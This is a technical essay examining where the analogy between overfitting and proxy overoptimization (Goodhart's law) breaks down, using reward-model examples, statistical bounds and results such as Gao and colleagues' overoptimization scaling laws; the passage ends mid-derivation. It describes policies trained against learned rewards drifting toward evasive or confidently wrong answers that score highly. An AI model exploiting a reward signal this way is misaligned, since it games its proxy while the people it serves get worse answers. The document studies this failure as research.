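# Where the analogy between proxy overoptimization and overfitting breaks down

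## The two failures and the claim that they are alike

Overfitting is a common failure in machine learning in which a model does well on its training examples by matching their accidental features, then does worse on new examples. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes those numbers until the model does well on a set of examples. Overfitting can happen when the examples are few and the formula is flexible.

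Another, older failure can occur without computers. People often cannot measure what they want, so they try to improve something measurable that usually goes along with it. A school system that wants educated children, for example, tries to raise test scores. For a while both improve, but then scores keep rising while education stops improving or gets worse. Economists call this Goodhart's law. AI researchers, who encounter it whenever they train a system hard against an imperfect score, tend to call it overoptimization.

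Several writers have said, or nearly said, that these are the same failure. The claim is appealing because machine learning has decades of theory and practice on overfitting. If a school that drills its pupils for the test is overfitting in the same sense as a model, schools could perhaps borrow the remedies for overfitting.

### The terms in one example

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that gives helpful answers. Helpfulness is the goal, but the company cannot measure it directly. Instead, it shows people pairs of answers, asks which is better, and collects 10,000 such comparisons. It then uses them to train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model gives any answer a score, and this score is the proxy, the measurable quantity that the company optimizes in place of the goal.

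The chatbot is a policy, meaning a rule or model that chooses outputs or actions. Given a question, it assigns a probability to each possible answer. Training shifts those probabilities toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

Both failures can happen here, in different places. Say the company trains the reward model on 8,000 comparisons and holds out the other 2,000 to check the result. If the reward model picks the answer people preferred in 95% of the training comparisons but only 70% of the held-out ones, it has overfitted, meaning that it does better on the finite sample it learned from than on new cases from the same source.

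Proxy overoptimization happens to the policy when training keeps raising the reward model's score after the answers have stopped getting more helpful, or have started getting less so. For instance, if the people who compared answers liked confident prose, the reward model will score confidence highly, and enough training will produce a chatbot that sounds sure of everything.

One more term describes how far training has moved the policy from its starting point. A common yardstick is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a given question, with $\pi_0$ the starting policy and $\pi$ the trained one, it is

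$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $y$ runs over the possible answers. It is zero when nothing has changed. If the chatbot at first chose evenly between two answers and now gives one of them 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37. If it gives that answer every time, the divergence is about 0.69. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the new answers are any good: it measures movement only.

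### The argument from overfitting

The best-known argument for the comparison is a blog post by the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, *Too much efficiency makes everything worse* (2022). He begins with an image classifier, a model that labels pictures as cats, dogs, frogs or trucks. His goal is high accuracy on a standard test set. Training on the test set would be cheating, so he trains on a different set of pictures as a proxy for it.

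He also replaces accuracy as the training target with a smooth quantity called cross-entropy, which improves as the model puts higher probability on the right label. Accuracy is a count of right and wrong labels and does not change smoothly as the parameters change, so the usual training methods cannot optimize it directly. The classifier's proxy therefore differs from its goal in both the pictures used and the quantity measured.

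At first the proxy and the goal both improve, because they are similar. Once training has exhausted that similarity, the proxy keeps improving but the goal stops. Sohl-Dickstein calls this overfitting and also an instance of Goodhart's law. If training continues, the goal often gets worse, sometimes without limit. He calls this last stage the strong version of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a measure effectively enough makes the thing it was supposed to measure much worse than it would have been with no optimization.

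He then extends the argument from machine learning to societies. They are getting more efficient at nearly everything, he argues, but most of what they pursue is only related to what people want. For example, paying scientists a bonus per publication is meant to speed up science, but pursuing the bonus efficiently leads to incorrect papers and paper mills. He calls his examples "possibly facile", but he is serious about the inference he draws from them. He writes that if the analogy is worth anything, it will be because some of the remedies transfer, and he offers six.

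| Remedy | In machine learning | Suggestions for elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Better-aligned proxies | Collect training examples that resemble the cases the model will meet | Change laws, incentives and norms so that they encourage the desired behaviour more directly |
| Regularization | Penalize large parameters, which keeps the model close to something simple | A small charge for every email; court fees that grow with the square of the number of lawsuits an organization starts |
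| Noise | Add random jitter to inputs, parameters or internal state | Quizzes at unannounced times; random delays of about a second in processing trades |
| Early stopping | Track the error on a further set of examples and stop training when it starts to rise | Suspend trading when volatility passes a threshold; leave little time between a call for proposals and the deadline |
| Less capacity | Use a model too small to overfit | Campaign finance limits; a cap of ten people on any lobbying group |
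| More capacity | Use a model so big that it can fit the training data without doing worse elsewhere | Basic research in clean energy; an end to all privacy, which he says he would find dystopian |

The last two rows look contradictory, but a small experiment explains why he lists both. He fitted three models to the same ten points. The model with 4 parameters couldn't pass through all the points, so it drew a smooth approximation. The model with 10 parameters could just reach every point, but only by swinging wildly everywhere else. The model with 10,000 parameters passed through every point and ran smoothly between them. On this account, overfitting is worst when a model's capacity roughly matches the difficulty of the proxy task, so either increasing or decreasing capacity from there helps.

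He would like researchers to connect overfitting to the social sciences mathematically. For example, he suggests using PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how much worse a model can do on new cases than on its sample, to work out how much power unions should have if the aim is to maximize workers' wealth. He concedes that this is far harder and less well defined than he makes it sound.

### A gap, or a fall

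Sohl-Dickstein writes in a footnote that the strong version of Goodhart's law is "not simply overfitting", because overfitting refers to the proxy getting better than the goal, while in the strong version the goal gets worse in absolute terms. Yet his main text does not keep the two distinct.

A classifier can overfit in the gap sense and still improve on new data. For example, it might label 80% of its training pictures and 78% of new ones correctly, then reach 99% and 85% after more training. The gap has grown from 2 points to 14, but the classifier is better at labeling new pictures. If the figures had instead been 99% and 70%, the gap would be even larger, but users would care about the drop in accuracy on new pictures.

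Other papers are no more consistent about which sense of overfitting they mean. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also treats overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, and its definition includes both senses: the model fits its training data so closely that this becomes counterproductive, and it cannot reproduce its performance on other data. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) uses a statistician's definition, in which an overfitted model has too weak a penalty on its coefficients, so its estimates vary too much from sample to sample and its predictions have a large error. This is much closer to the absolute sense because it concerns the error rather than the gap.

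Formal work on Goodhart's law distinguishes useless optimization from harmful optimization. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, $M = G + \xi$. This covers classifiers, where $G$ is the model's average performance over all the data its source could produce and $M$ is its average performance on the training set. They then examine the correlation between proxy and goal among only the options with the highest proxy values. They call it weak Goodhart if the correlation has dropped to about zero, which makes further optimization useless, and strong Goodhart if it has turned negative, which makes further optimization harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes the same distinction.

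Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a milder outcome, which they call benign. The proxy loses its correlation with the goal among the top options, but the goal still rises toward its maximum. This can happen when the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed. The proxy may then overstate the goal by more and more, but the highest-scoring option is still a good choice.

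The two senses of overfitting, a gap between proxy and goal and a fall in the goal itself, call for opposite responses. A head teacher whose pupils gained 20 points on the test and 5 points' worth of understanding should discount the scores and keep teaching. If understanding fell, she should stop whatever raised the scores. Sliding between the two senses also makes the comparison seem better supported than it is. Gaps between performance on training data and on new data are everywhere in machine learning, and a reader who agrees that "overfitting is pervasive" is thinking of those. The conclusion about schools and markets requires the goal to fall, which happens much less regularly. Sohl-Dickstein's own 10,000-parameter model reduces its error on the ten points to zero, the most that optimization can achieve, and still behaves well between them.

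It is cleanest to keep the word overfitting for the gap and to say strong Goodhart when further optimization makes the goal worse.

### What Goodhart said

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account in Goodhart's voice that a central-banking blog posted without giving its origin, describes the background. Central banks had begun to steer the money supply to control inflation, and each chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would explain some of that, but the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. The account calls the law a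 "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The version most people quote came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which is about audit in British universities. The more everyone there expects to get an upper second-class degree, the less well it distinguishes between students. "When a measure becomes a target," she wrote, "it ceases to be a good measure." Her sentence is about measures, while Goodhart's is about regularities that policymakers try to use as levers. The claim that the goal gets worse appears only in the strong version.

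Both sentences are loose enough to cover several mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort them into four:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some noise, so picking the highest proxy value also picks lucky noise.
- Extremal: optimization moves into regions where the proxy takes unusual values and the old relationship to the goal no longer holds.
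- Causal: the optimizer's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises the grades by editing them.
- Adversarial: someone else with different aims responds to the proxy and corrupts it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) relates the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation (estimating within the range of the data) and extrapolation (guessing beyond it). In textbook overfitting, the new cases come from the same source as the old ones, so the analogy seems to fit some of the four types of Goodhart's law better than others.

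### The question to ask

We can separate the cases by asking whether a proxy's failure would disappear if we had built the proxy from unlimited data of the same kind and from the same source.

The distance between a proxy and a goal has two parts. Sampling error is the difference between the proxy's value on a finite sample and the value it would have with unlimited data of the same kind. Specification error is the difference between that unlimited-data value and the goal. Unlimited data would remove sampling error but leave specification error unchanged. In the classifier, training on unlimited pictures like those in the test set would close the gap between results on the training set and the test set. Cross-entropy would still differ from accuracy, but that mismatch can be harmless because a model that gets every probability right also picks the label most likely to be correct.

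The chatbot could still fail even with unlimited comparisons. The company would know exactly which answers people prefer when they see them in pairs, but if people prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant correct ones, the reward model would reproduce that preference without noise.

Goodhart's recent work with Hennessy describes another case, in which a statistician fits a formula to perfectly clean training data. After she publishes the formula, people change the facts about themselves that it uses, to the extent that it is worth their while. If she keeps using the same formula, her predictions will be biased despite the clean data.

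## Why more data cures overfitting, and what it leaves in place

Suppose the company from the chatbot example has trained 1,000 versions and wants to release the best one. It asks every version the same 100 questions, has people mark each answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and picks the version with the highest approval rate. The winner will probably do worse on new questions, because choosing the top scorer is enough to overfit. Even if people would approve of exactly half of every version's answers in the long run, the luckiest of the 1,000 versions would get about 66 thumbs-up out of 100.

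More questions cure this. With 10,000 questions, the luckiest of those equally good versions would score about 51.6%, and the company would see that no version was meaningfully better than the rest.

### One guarantee for all the candidates

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, bounds the sampling error for a single version. If the company draws $n$ questions at random, the probability that the version's observed approval rate differs from its true rate by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With 100 questions, the company can be 95% confident that the observed rate is within 0.14 of the true one.

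That works for a version the company named before it looked at the results, but not for the winner, because the company picked it for its score. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that Hoeffding's inequality requires the model and the sample to be independent, but the chosen model depends on the sample. Theorists get round this with a stronger guarantee, called uniform convergence, that every candidate's observed rate is close to its true rate at the same time.

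For a finite set of candidates the proof is short, and Zhao (2026) sets it out in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Call the set $H$ and the number of candidates $|H|$. The probability that at least one candidate's rate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most $2|H|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Set this equal to a small number $\delta$, the risk of failure that the company will accept, and solve for $\varepsilon$:

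$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|H|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate's observed rate is within this bound of its true rate. For 1,000 candidates and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 0.23 with 100 questions and 0.023 with 10,000.

The guarantee holds for all the candidates at once, so when $n$ is large, hard optimization does no harm here, however the company searches. It could hire someone to find the version with the most misleading score, and with 10,000 questions that score would still be within 0.023 of the truth. Searching more widely adds little error, because the number of candidates enters the bound only through its logarithm. Going from 1,000 versions to a million would raise the bound from 0.023 to 0.030, and about 65% more questions would bring it back down.

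The proof counts candidates, so it doesn't apply to a model whose parameters can take any value. For such models, theorists count the ways a family of models can label a finite set of examples. Even for an infinite family, that number can be small enough to give a similar guarantee. For large neural networks, the guarantee is usually worthless, because it is informative only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters, and many networks in use have far more parameters than examples. Zhang and colleagues, in experiments that Zhao recounts, trained networks to fit randomly assigned labels almost perfectly. Networks that flexible still do well on new cases when the labels are real. Explaining why requires looking at the data and at the particular solution training finds. The explanation must also account for double descent, in which error on new cases rises and then falls again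 as models grow. For a fixed network, the sampling error still disappears as the amount of data grows without limit, but the classical guarantee requires much more data than the networks seem to need.

### What a bad proxy can cost

The company wants helpful answers but has been counting approved ones. For a version $a$, let $G(a)$ be the share of its answers that are helpful, $P(a)$ the approval rate it would get with unlimited questions, and $\hat P(a)$ its approval rate on the actual sample. The gap between $\hat P(a)$ and $P(a)$ is the sampling error, and the gap between $P(a)$ and $G(a)$ is the specification error. Let $s$ be the largest sampling error for any version, and $m$ the largest specification error.

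The company picks $\hat a$, the version with the highest $\hat P$. The version it should have picked is $a^*$, with the highest $G$. We can bound the cost of the mistake by moving from one to the other in steps:

$$G(a^*) \le \hat P(a^*) + s + m \le \hat P(\hat a) + s + m \le G(\hat a) + 2s + 2m$$

The outer steps swap the goal for the observed proxy and back again, and each swap costs at most $s + m$. The middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the best observed score. So

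$$G(a^*) - G(\hat a) \le 2s + 2m$$

Picking the proxy's best option instead of the goal's best option lowers the goal by at most twice the largest sampling error plus twice the largest specification error. Only the sampling error shrinks as $n$ grows. Suppose approval differs from helpfulness by up to 0.1 for some versions. With 100 questions, the company could lose up to 0.66 in helpfulness, of which 0.46 comes from sampling. With 10,000 it could lose about 0.25, and with unlimited questions it could still lose 0.2.

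The company might also lose nothing. If people approve of every version 10 percentage points too often, the specification error is 0.1 but the ranking is still correct. The ranking can be wrong when the error differs between versions. Suppose a bluffing version helps 60% of the time and gets 70% approval, while a careful one helps 78% of the time and gets 68% approval. The company picks the bluffing version and loses 0.18, just under the limit of 0.2. The inequality is an upper bound, so specification error can cause harm but doesn't always.

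Both $s$ and $m$ are the largest errors over every option the optimizer could choose. An average wouldn't work because the optimizer can pick the option whose error raises its score the most. The company could reduce the largest sampling error because it tested all 1,000 versions. This is harder with a reward model, because people rate only a tiny fraction of the answers a chatbot could give, and the model has to estimate the rest.

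### A straight line fitted to one hour of homework

Let $x$ be the hours of homework a school sets each night, and suppose the goal is how much pupils learn, given by $x - x^2/4$. Learning peaks at two hours, returns to zero at four, and falls to −3 at six, where exhausted pupils are much worse off than with no homework.

The school has data only from pupils who did between zero and one hour, spread evenly over that range. The measurements are perfect and unlimited in number. The school fits a straight line, and the best one predicts learning of about $0.04 + 0.75x$. It explains about 99.3% of the variation in learning ($R^2$), and does just as well on held-out pupils, because they also did between zero and one hour. In that range it is never off by more than about 0.04.

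The line always rises, so a school that optimizes it will set as much homework as it can. If the limit is one or two hours, setting the maximum is the best available choice, and two hours is the best amount overall. The line fails only beyond two hours. At six hours, it predicts learning of about 4.5, but the goal's actual value is −3. The line performs exactly as well on new pupils as on old ones, so it isn't overfitted, but the school has still made its pupils worse off by optimizing it.

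More points between zero and one would not move the line. A quadratic model would fix the problem, since the true curve is a quadratic and three exact points determine it. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a general version of this. Covariate shift means that the mix of cases changes while the right answer for each case stays the same. A model is well specified if some setting of its parameters gives the true relationship. For a large set of problems that meet both conditions, fitting the model to the old data by ordinary maximum likelihood is enough to find the best predictor for the new cases.

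More data can then reduce the error as usual, though more of it is needed. Suppose each pupil's measured learning carries a random error of about 0.1. A quadratic fitted to 100 pupils would typically be off by about 4 at six hours. With 10,000 pupils it would be off by about 0.4, and with a million by about 0.04. The straight line would be off by 7.5 at all three sample sizes.

When the model family is wrong, unlimited data only bring the model to the best fit for the old mix of cases. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023), summarizing work by Shimodaira, notes that this fit can differ drastically from the best fit for the new mix. A common correction gives extra weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. The school can't use it because no pupil in its data did close to six hours.

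A fit can go wrong even when a good model is among the candidates. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) constructs such a case with only two candidates. In a version with illustrative numbers, the first candidate is off by 0.05 everywhere, while the second is exactly right on 99% of the old cases and off by slightly less than 0.5 on the remaining 1%. The second has a slightly smaller average squared error on the old cases, so least squares chooses it even with unlimited data. If the new cases all come from the bad 1%, its squared error on them is about 100 times the first candidate's.

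Amortila and colleagues also give a method that avoids this. It compares two candidates only on cases where their predictions differ widely. In the example, those are the 1% of cases where the second candidate does badly, so the method rejects that candidate without any information about the new cases. This shows that some of the loss that remains with unlimited data comes from how people fit models and can be removed with better statistics. But the method needs a candidate that is close to the truth everywhere. No straight line meets that condition in the homework example, because each one misses the curve by more than 1.1 somewhere between zero and six hours.

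### Four kinds of unlimited data

People who say that more data would solve a proxy problem can mean quite different things by it.

"More data" most plainly means more samples from the original distribution, such as more pupils who do up to an hour of homework, and this kind of data cures overfitting.

The data could also cover every option, with pupils doing anything from zero to six hours of homework. A school with a flexible model would then choose well, but a school that fitted a straight line would still choose badly. The best line through evenly spread data from zero to six hours is $1.5 - 0.5x$, which slopes downward, so the school would set no homework and miss the gain of 1 from setting two hours. That is still far better than setting six hours.

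A third meaning is truthful labels, which record the goal itself. In the chatbot example, experts might check whether each answer is correct, instead of people choosing the one they like. The homework data already had truthful labels, but the line still failed. A reward model can also generalize badly from correct labels, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists among the fundamental difficulties of training on human judgments.

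*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) finds that several reward functions will often fit the same source of data, even in the limit of infinite data, which is one reason more data may not prevent overoptimization. Sometimes this ambiguity is harmless. Under the usual model of pairwise comparisons, people's choices depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes neither the comparisons nor the best answer. The ambiguity matters when the reward functions give different options the highest score, which can happen if some options never appear in the data.

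Finally, by "more data" people may mean data gathered after optimization. The school sets six hours of homework, measures what happens, and refits its model. Only these data can come from the conditions that the optimizer has created, but the school gets them after the damage is done.

The table assumes an unlimited amount of each kind of data. Only the column for truthful labels changes the labels, and it keeps the old cases.

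| Failure | More draws of the old kind | Draws covering every option | Truthful labels | Data gathered after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in a finite sample | Cured | Cured | Cured | Cured for the options now in use |
| Bad extrapolation, as with the line at six hours | Survives | Cured if the model is flexible enough | Survives | Cured for the options now in use, if the model is flexible enough |
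| Labels that record the wrong thing, as when people prefer confident answers | Survives | Survives | Cured for cases like the old ones | Survives |
| A link that breaks when someone acts on it, as when a teacher edits grades | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives, but shows up if someone also measures the goal |
| People who change their behaviour to suit a formula | Survives | Survives | Survives | Cured until they adapt to the new formula |

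More data doesn't help in the row about edited grades, even if it covers pupils with every possible grade. Those pupils earned their grades, so the school can't learn from them what happens to a pupil whose teacher simply types in a better one.

Combining all the columns would cure nearly every problem. The school would then have accurate labels for every option, under the conditions its own choices create, and would collect new ones whenever people adapted. But that would mean measuring the goal directly, and a school that could do that wouldn't need a proxy.

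### Overoptimization as a failure to generalize

Many machine-learning researchers would say that this overstates the difference between overfitting and overoptimization. In their view, both are failures to generalize, and overoptimization differs only because the optimizer has changed which cases occur (distribution shift).

The description fits the chatbot well, because its reward model learned from answers that earlier versions gave, and training then pushed the chatbot toward answers that were rare or absent in those data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics of such training, describes the problem partly in these terms. It concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough, because the reward model must be reliable on whatever answers the optimizer moves toward.

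A very small average error can then lead to a policy whose answers are all worthless. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the rated answers is evasive in a particular way, and each of these is worth 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the reward model gives it 1. The reward model scores every other answer correctly, and none of those is worth more than 0.9. Its mean squared error is only 0.0001, and a held-out set of 2,000 comparisons would probably contain no evasive answers. A policy optimized hard enough against this reward model will give an evasive answer every time, so its true score will be 0.

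Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a formula for how far such an error can grow. Take a single question, and let $\pi_0$ be the policy whose answers people rated and $\pi$ the optimized one. The reward model's error in scoring the new policy, averaged over that policy's answers, is at most

$$\sqrt{\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}} \times \sqrt{\text{mean squared error on answers from } \pi_0}$$

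The factor on the left measures coverage. It equals 1 if the policy hasn't moved, and it grows as the policy favours answers that were rare in the data. In the example it is 100 and the square root of the mean squared error is 0.01, so their product is 1, which is exactly the reward model's error on the new policy.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study this mismatch between a reward model's error and the quality of the policy it produces. They prove that a low enough expected error guarantees a good policy even in the worst case, but also that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic sources of data for which a reward model can meet that level and still lead to a bad policy. The evasive answer shows how both can be true. If the mean squared error were 0.00000001, the reward model could be off by at most 0.01 on an answer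 that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the data, and the policy would be safe. But whatever error we accept, a bad answer could be so rare that the reward model could get it completely wrong and stay within the limit. Fluri and colleagues find similar problems when training penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simple way to optimize against a reward model, in which the chatbot draws $N$ answers to a question and returns the one with the highest score. One part of the paper's upper bound on the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. Another part grows like $\sqrt{N}$ times the reward model's typical error, because more draws also turn up more of the rare answers that the reward model scores wrongly. The paper proves that in some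 cases the loss does grow at about that rate. In the example above, the chance of returning the evasive answer is 1% with 100 draws and 63% with 10,000.

Huang and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the reward model's errors, but the effect of adding candidates is different. When the company chose among chatbot versions, going from 1,000 candidates to a million raised the possible error by less than a third. In best-of-$N$, going from 1,000 draws to a million can multiply the harmful part of the bound by more than 30. The company had tested every version on the same large set of questions, whereas nobody has tested most of the answers that a million draws turn up.

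Better algorithms can remove some of the danger. Huang and colleagues give one that is deliberately pessimistic about answers the base policy would rarely produce, and its guarantee does not worsen as $N$ grows. But they also prove that, for a fixed reward model error, every method has a minimum worst-case loss that more computation cannot reduce. This minimum is larger when the base policy produces good answers less often.

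Other results specify more precisely which data is needed. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) considers a good option that appears in many comparisons and a poor option that appears in only one. The poor option may win that comparison by chance, and the paper proves that this can lead many training methods to a very bad policy. More comparisons of the poor option would cure this sampling error. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies which answers a company should send for accurate rating if it can then correct its reward model. Its bound on the loss depends on how well the corrected model fits the rated answers, and on how well those answers cover the whole path of policies from the one that is best for the corrected model to the one that is best for the goal.

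### Failures that distribution shift does not explain

The objection holds in many cases. The homework line, the evasive answer and the option with one lucky comparison are failures to generalize, and coverage theory identifies the data that would have prevented them. It also explains when more data from the old source is enough. An answer that makes up 1 in 10,000 of the data will appear about 1,000 times in ten million examples, and a flexible reward model can learn from that. If the old source never produces an answer, that answer will never appear in the data, and the coverage factor in Tang and colleagues' formula is then infinite.

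The objection fails when the labels record the wrong thing. Suppose the company collects unlimited comparisons of exactly the answers that its optimized chatbot gives, so the training data matches the cases where it uses the reward model. If people prefer confident mistakes, the reward model will still give those mistakes higher scores, even though it has generalized as well as possible.

The coverage theorems don't contradict this, because they define the reward model's error relative to the true reward. Bad labels make that error large, and more of them won't reduce it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that one typically can't observe this error from preference labels. So a company could measure its coverage, multiply it by the error on held-out comparisons, and get a reassuring number that is unrelated to helpfulness.

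Distribution shift and bad labels can also combine. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the reward as a weighted average of how acceptable an answer really is and some spurious feature that the preference data also reward, such as, perhaps, a confident tone. As long as confident answers are usually right, the reward predicts acceptability well. But optimization can favour answers that sound confident but are wrong, and the paper constructs a case in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward was predictive beforehand. The failure appears when the distribution shifts, but the spurious feature was already in the reward.

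The theory of covariate shift assumes that the right answer for each case stays the same, and causal failures and adaptation break that assumption. Amortila and colleagues let even an adversary choose the new cases, within limits set by how common such cases were in the old data, but they still need this assumption. When a teacher edits grades, the right answer changes because the same grade then corresponds to less education. It also changes when people rearrange the facts that a published formula uses.

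If we widened the term "distribution shift" to include changes like these, every failure of a proxy that once tracked its goal would count as a failure to generalize, but the guarantees still wouldn't cover the added cases. The formula for the evasive answer works because the old data limit how wrong the reward model can be about each answer. Hennessy and Goodhart's statistician has no such limit on her error, because her records, however many she has, describe people who had not yet seen her formula.

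## Learned reward models, where the analogy holds best

Coverage theory gives an upper limit on the harm a reward model's errors can do. To find the actual harm, researchers have to keep optimizing after answers start to get worse, and measure the goal throughout. When the goal is human approval, that takes a very large number of ratings. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a model in place of the raters. Their curves are the best-known measurements of overoptimization, and they look a lot like overfitting curves.

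### A model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues used language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the gold reward, so its score counted as the truth. The policy generated 100,000 pairs of answers, each pair to the same prompt, and the gold model always labelled the higher-scoring answer as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. The researchers held out 10,000 of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

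They then optimized policies against each proxy, using either best-of-$N$ or reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's parameters in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. They recorded the gold score throughout, but the optimizer used only the proxy score.

One example from the paper uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy with 12 million parameters.

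| Answers drawn | Answer returned | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score can't fall as more answers are drawn, because the earlier ones are still available. The gold score varies erratically on a single question, but its average over many questions rises smoothly, peaks and then falls.

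### Where the gold reward peaks

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-$N$, Gao and colleagues calculate the divergence from $N$ alone, as $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. They set the average gold reward of the starting policy to zero and found that these formulas fit the rest:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

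The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes the losses that build up with distance. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy.

For best-of-$N$, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the curve peaks at a distance of $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ would therefore double both the height of the peak and the distance to it.

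Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The gold reward then peaks at 1.25, where $d = 2.5$. This is a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 draws. The gold reward falls to about 1.16 at 60,000 draws and wouldn't return to zero until about 200 billion. So best-of-$N$ can pass its peak without losing much gold reward, since each further unit of KL divergence takes nearly three times as many draws.

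For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta \ln d$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta$ times that distance. This formula can't hold near $d = 0$, where its slope would be infinite. Reinforcement learning also uses about ten times more KL divergence than best-of-$N$ for the same improvement, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*. A given KL divergence therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in both methods.

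Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, then ran the experiment up to 60,000 draws and found that the formula still held.

They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. They interpret $\beta$ mostly as a measure of this effect and connect $\alpha$ with regressional Goodhart. When Gao presented the paper on a forum, one commenter doubted that the effects separate so cleanly. Someone replied defending the separation for one simple kind of noise, but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry".

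### New comparisons and repeated ones

If the gap between proxy and gold reward behaves like overfitting, more data should shrink it. Training a 12-million-parameter proxy on more comparisons did reduce overoptimization, and it also raised gold scores, though $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the proxy.

Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and the policies optimized against them gained little. Above that threshold, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies didn't cross the threshold much earlier, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result contradicts some of OpenAI's other internal findings and may be specific to their setup.

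The threshold might instead reflect too little training, since a proxy trained on fewer comparisons also takes fewer training steps. To check, the paper compared one pass over 2,000 comparisons, four passes over the same 2,000, and one pass over 8,000. The losses on held-out comparisons were 0.686, 0.684 and 0.655 respectively, where random guessing gives about 0.693. Relative to one pass over 2,000, the four passes left the gold score unchanged, but the 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially.

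The proxies lacked information that new samples supplied, which is strong evidence that limited data was a large part of the problem. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two proxies with the same held-out loss would withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and the amount of data used to train them, but they found only weak evidence for this.

### The price of a higher peak

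Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose the rule for data size that Gao and colleagues lacked. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, the gain in gold reward grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

They derive it from a simple model. Imagine a huge pool of possible answers, each with a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given question makes a random fraction $p$ of the answers relevant. The policy sees the results of $M$ comparisons and picks a relevant answer. Whoever chose the pairs to compare knew nothing about the rewards or the question. On average, the policy's gain is then at most

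$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof gives two upper bounds on the policy's gain, and the lower one applies. The first comes from the limit on how far the policy can move. A policy that ignores the rewards gains nothing on average, and by a standard inequality, a policy that moves away from it can gain at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. This bound is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

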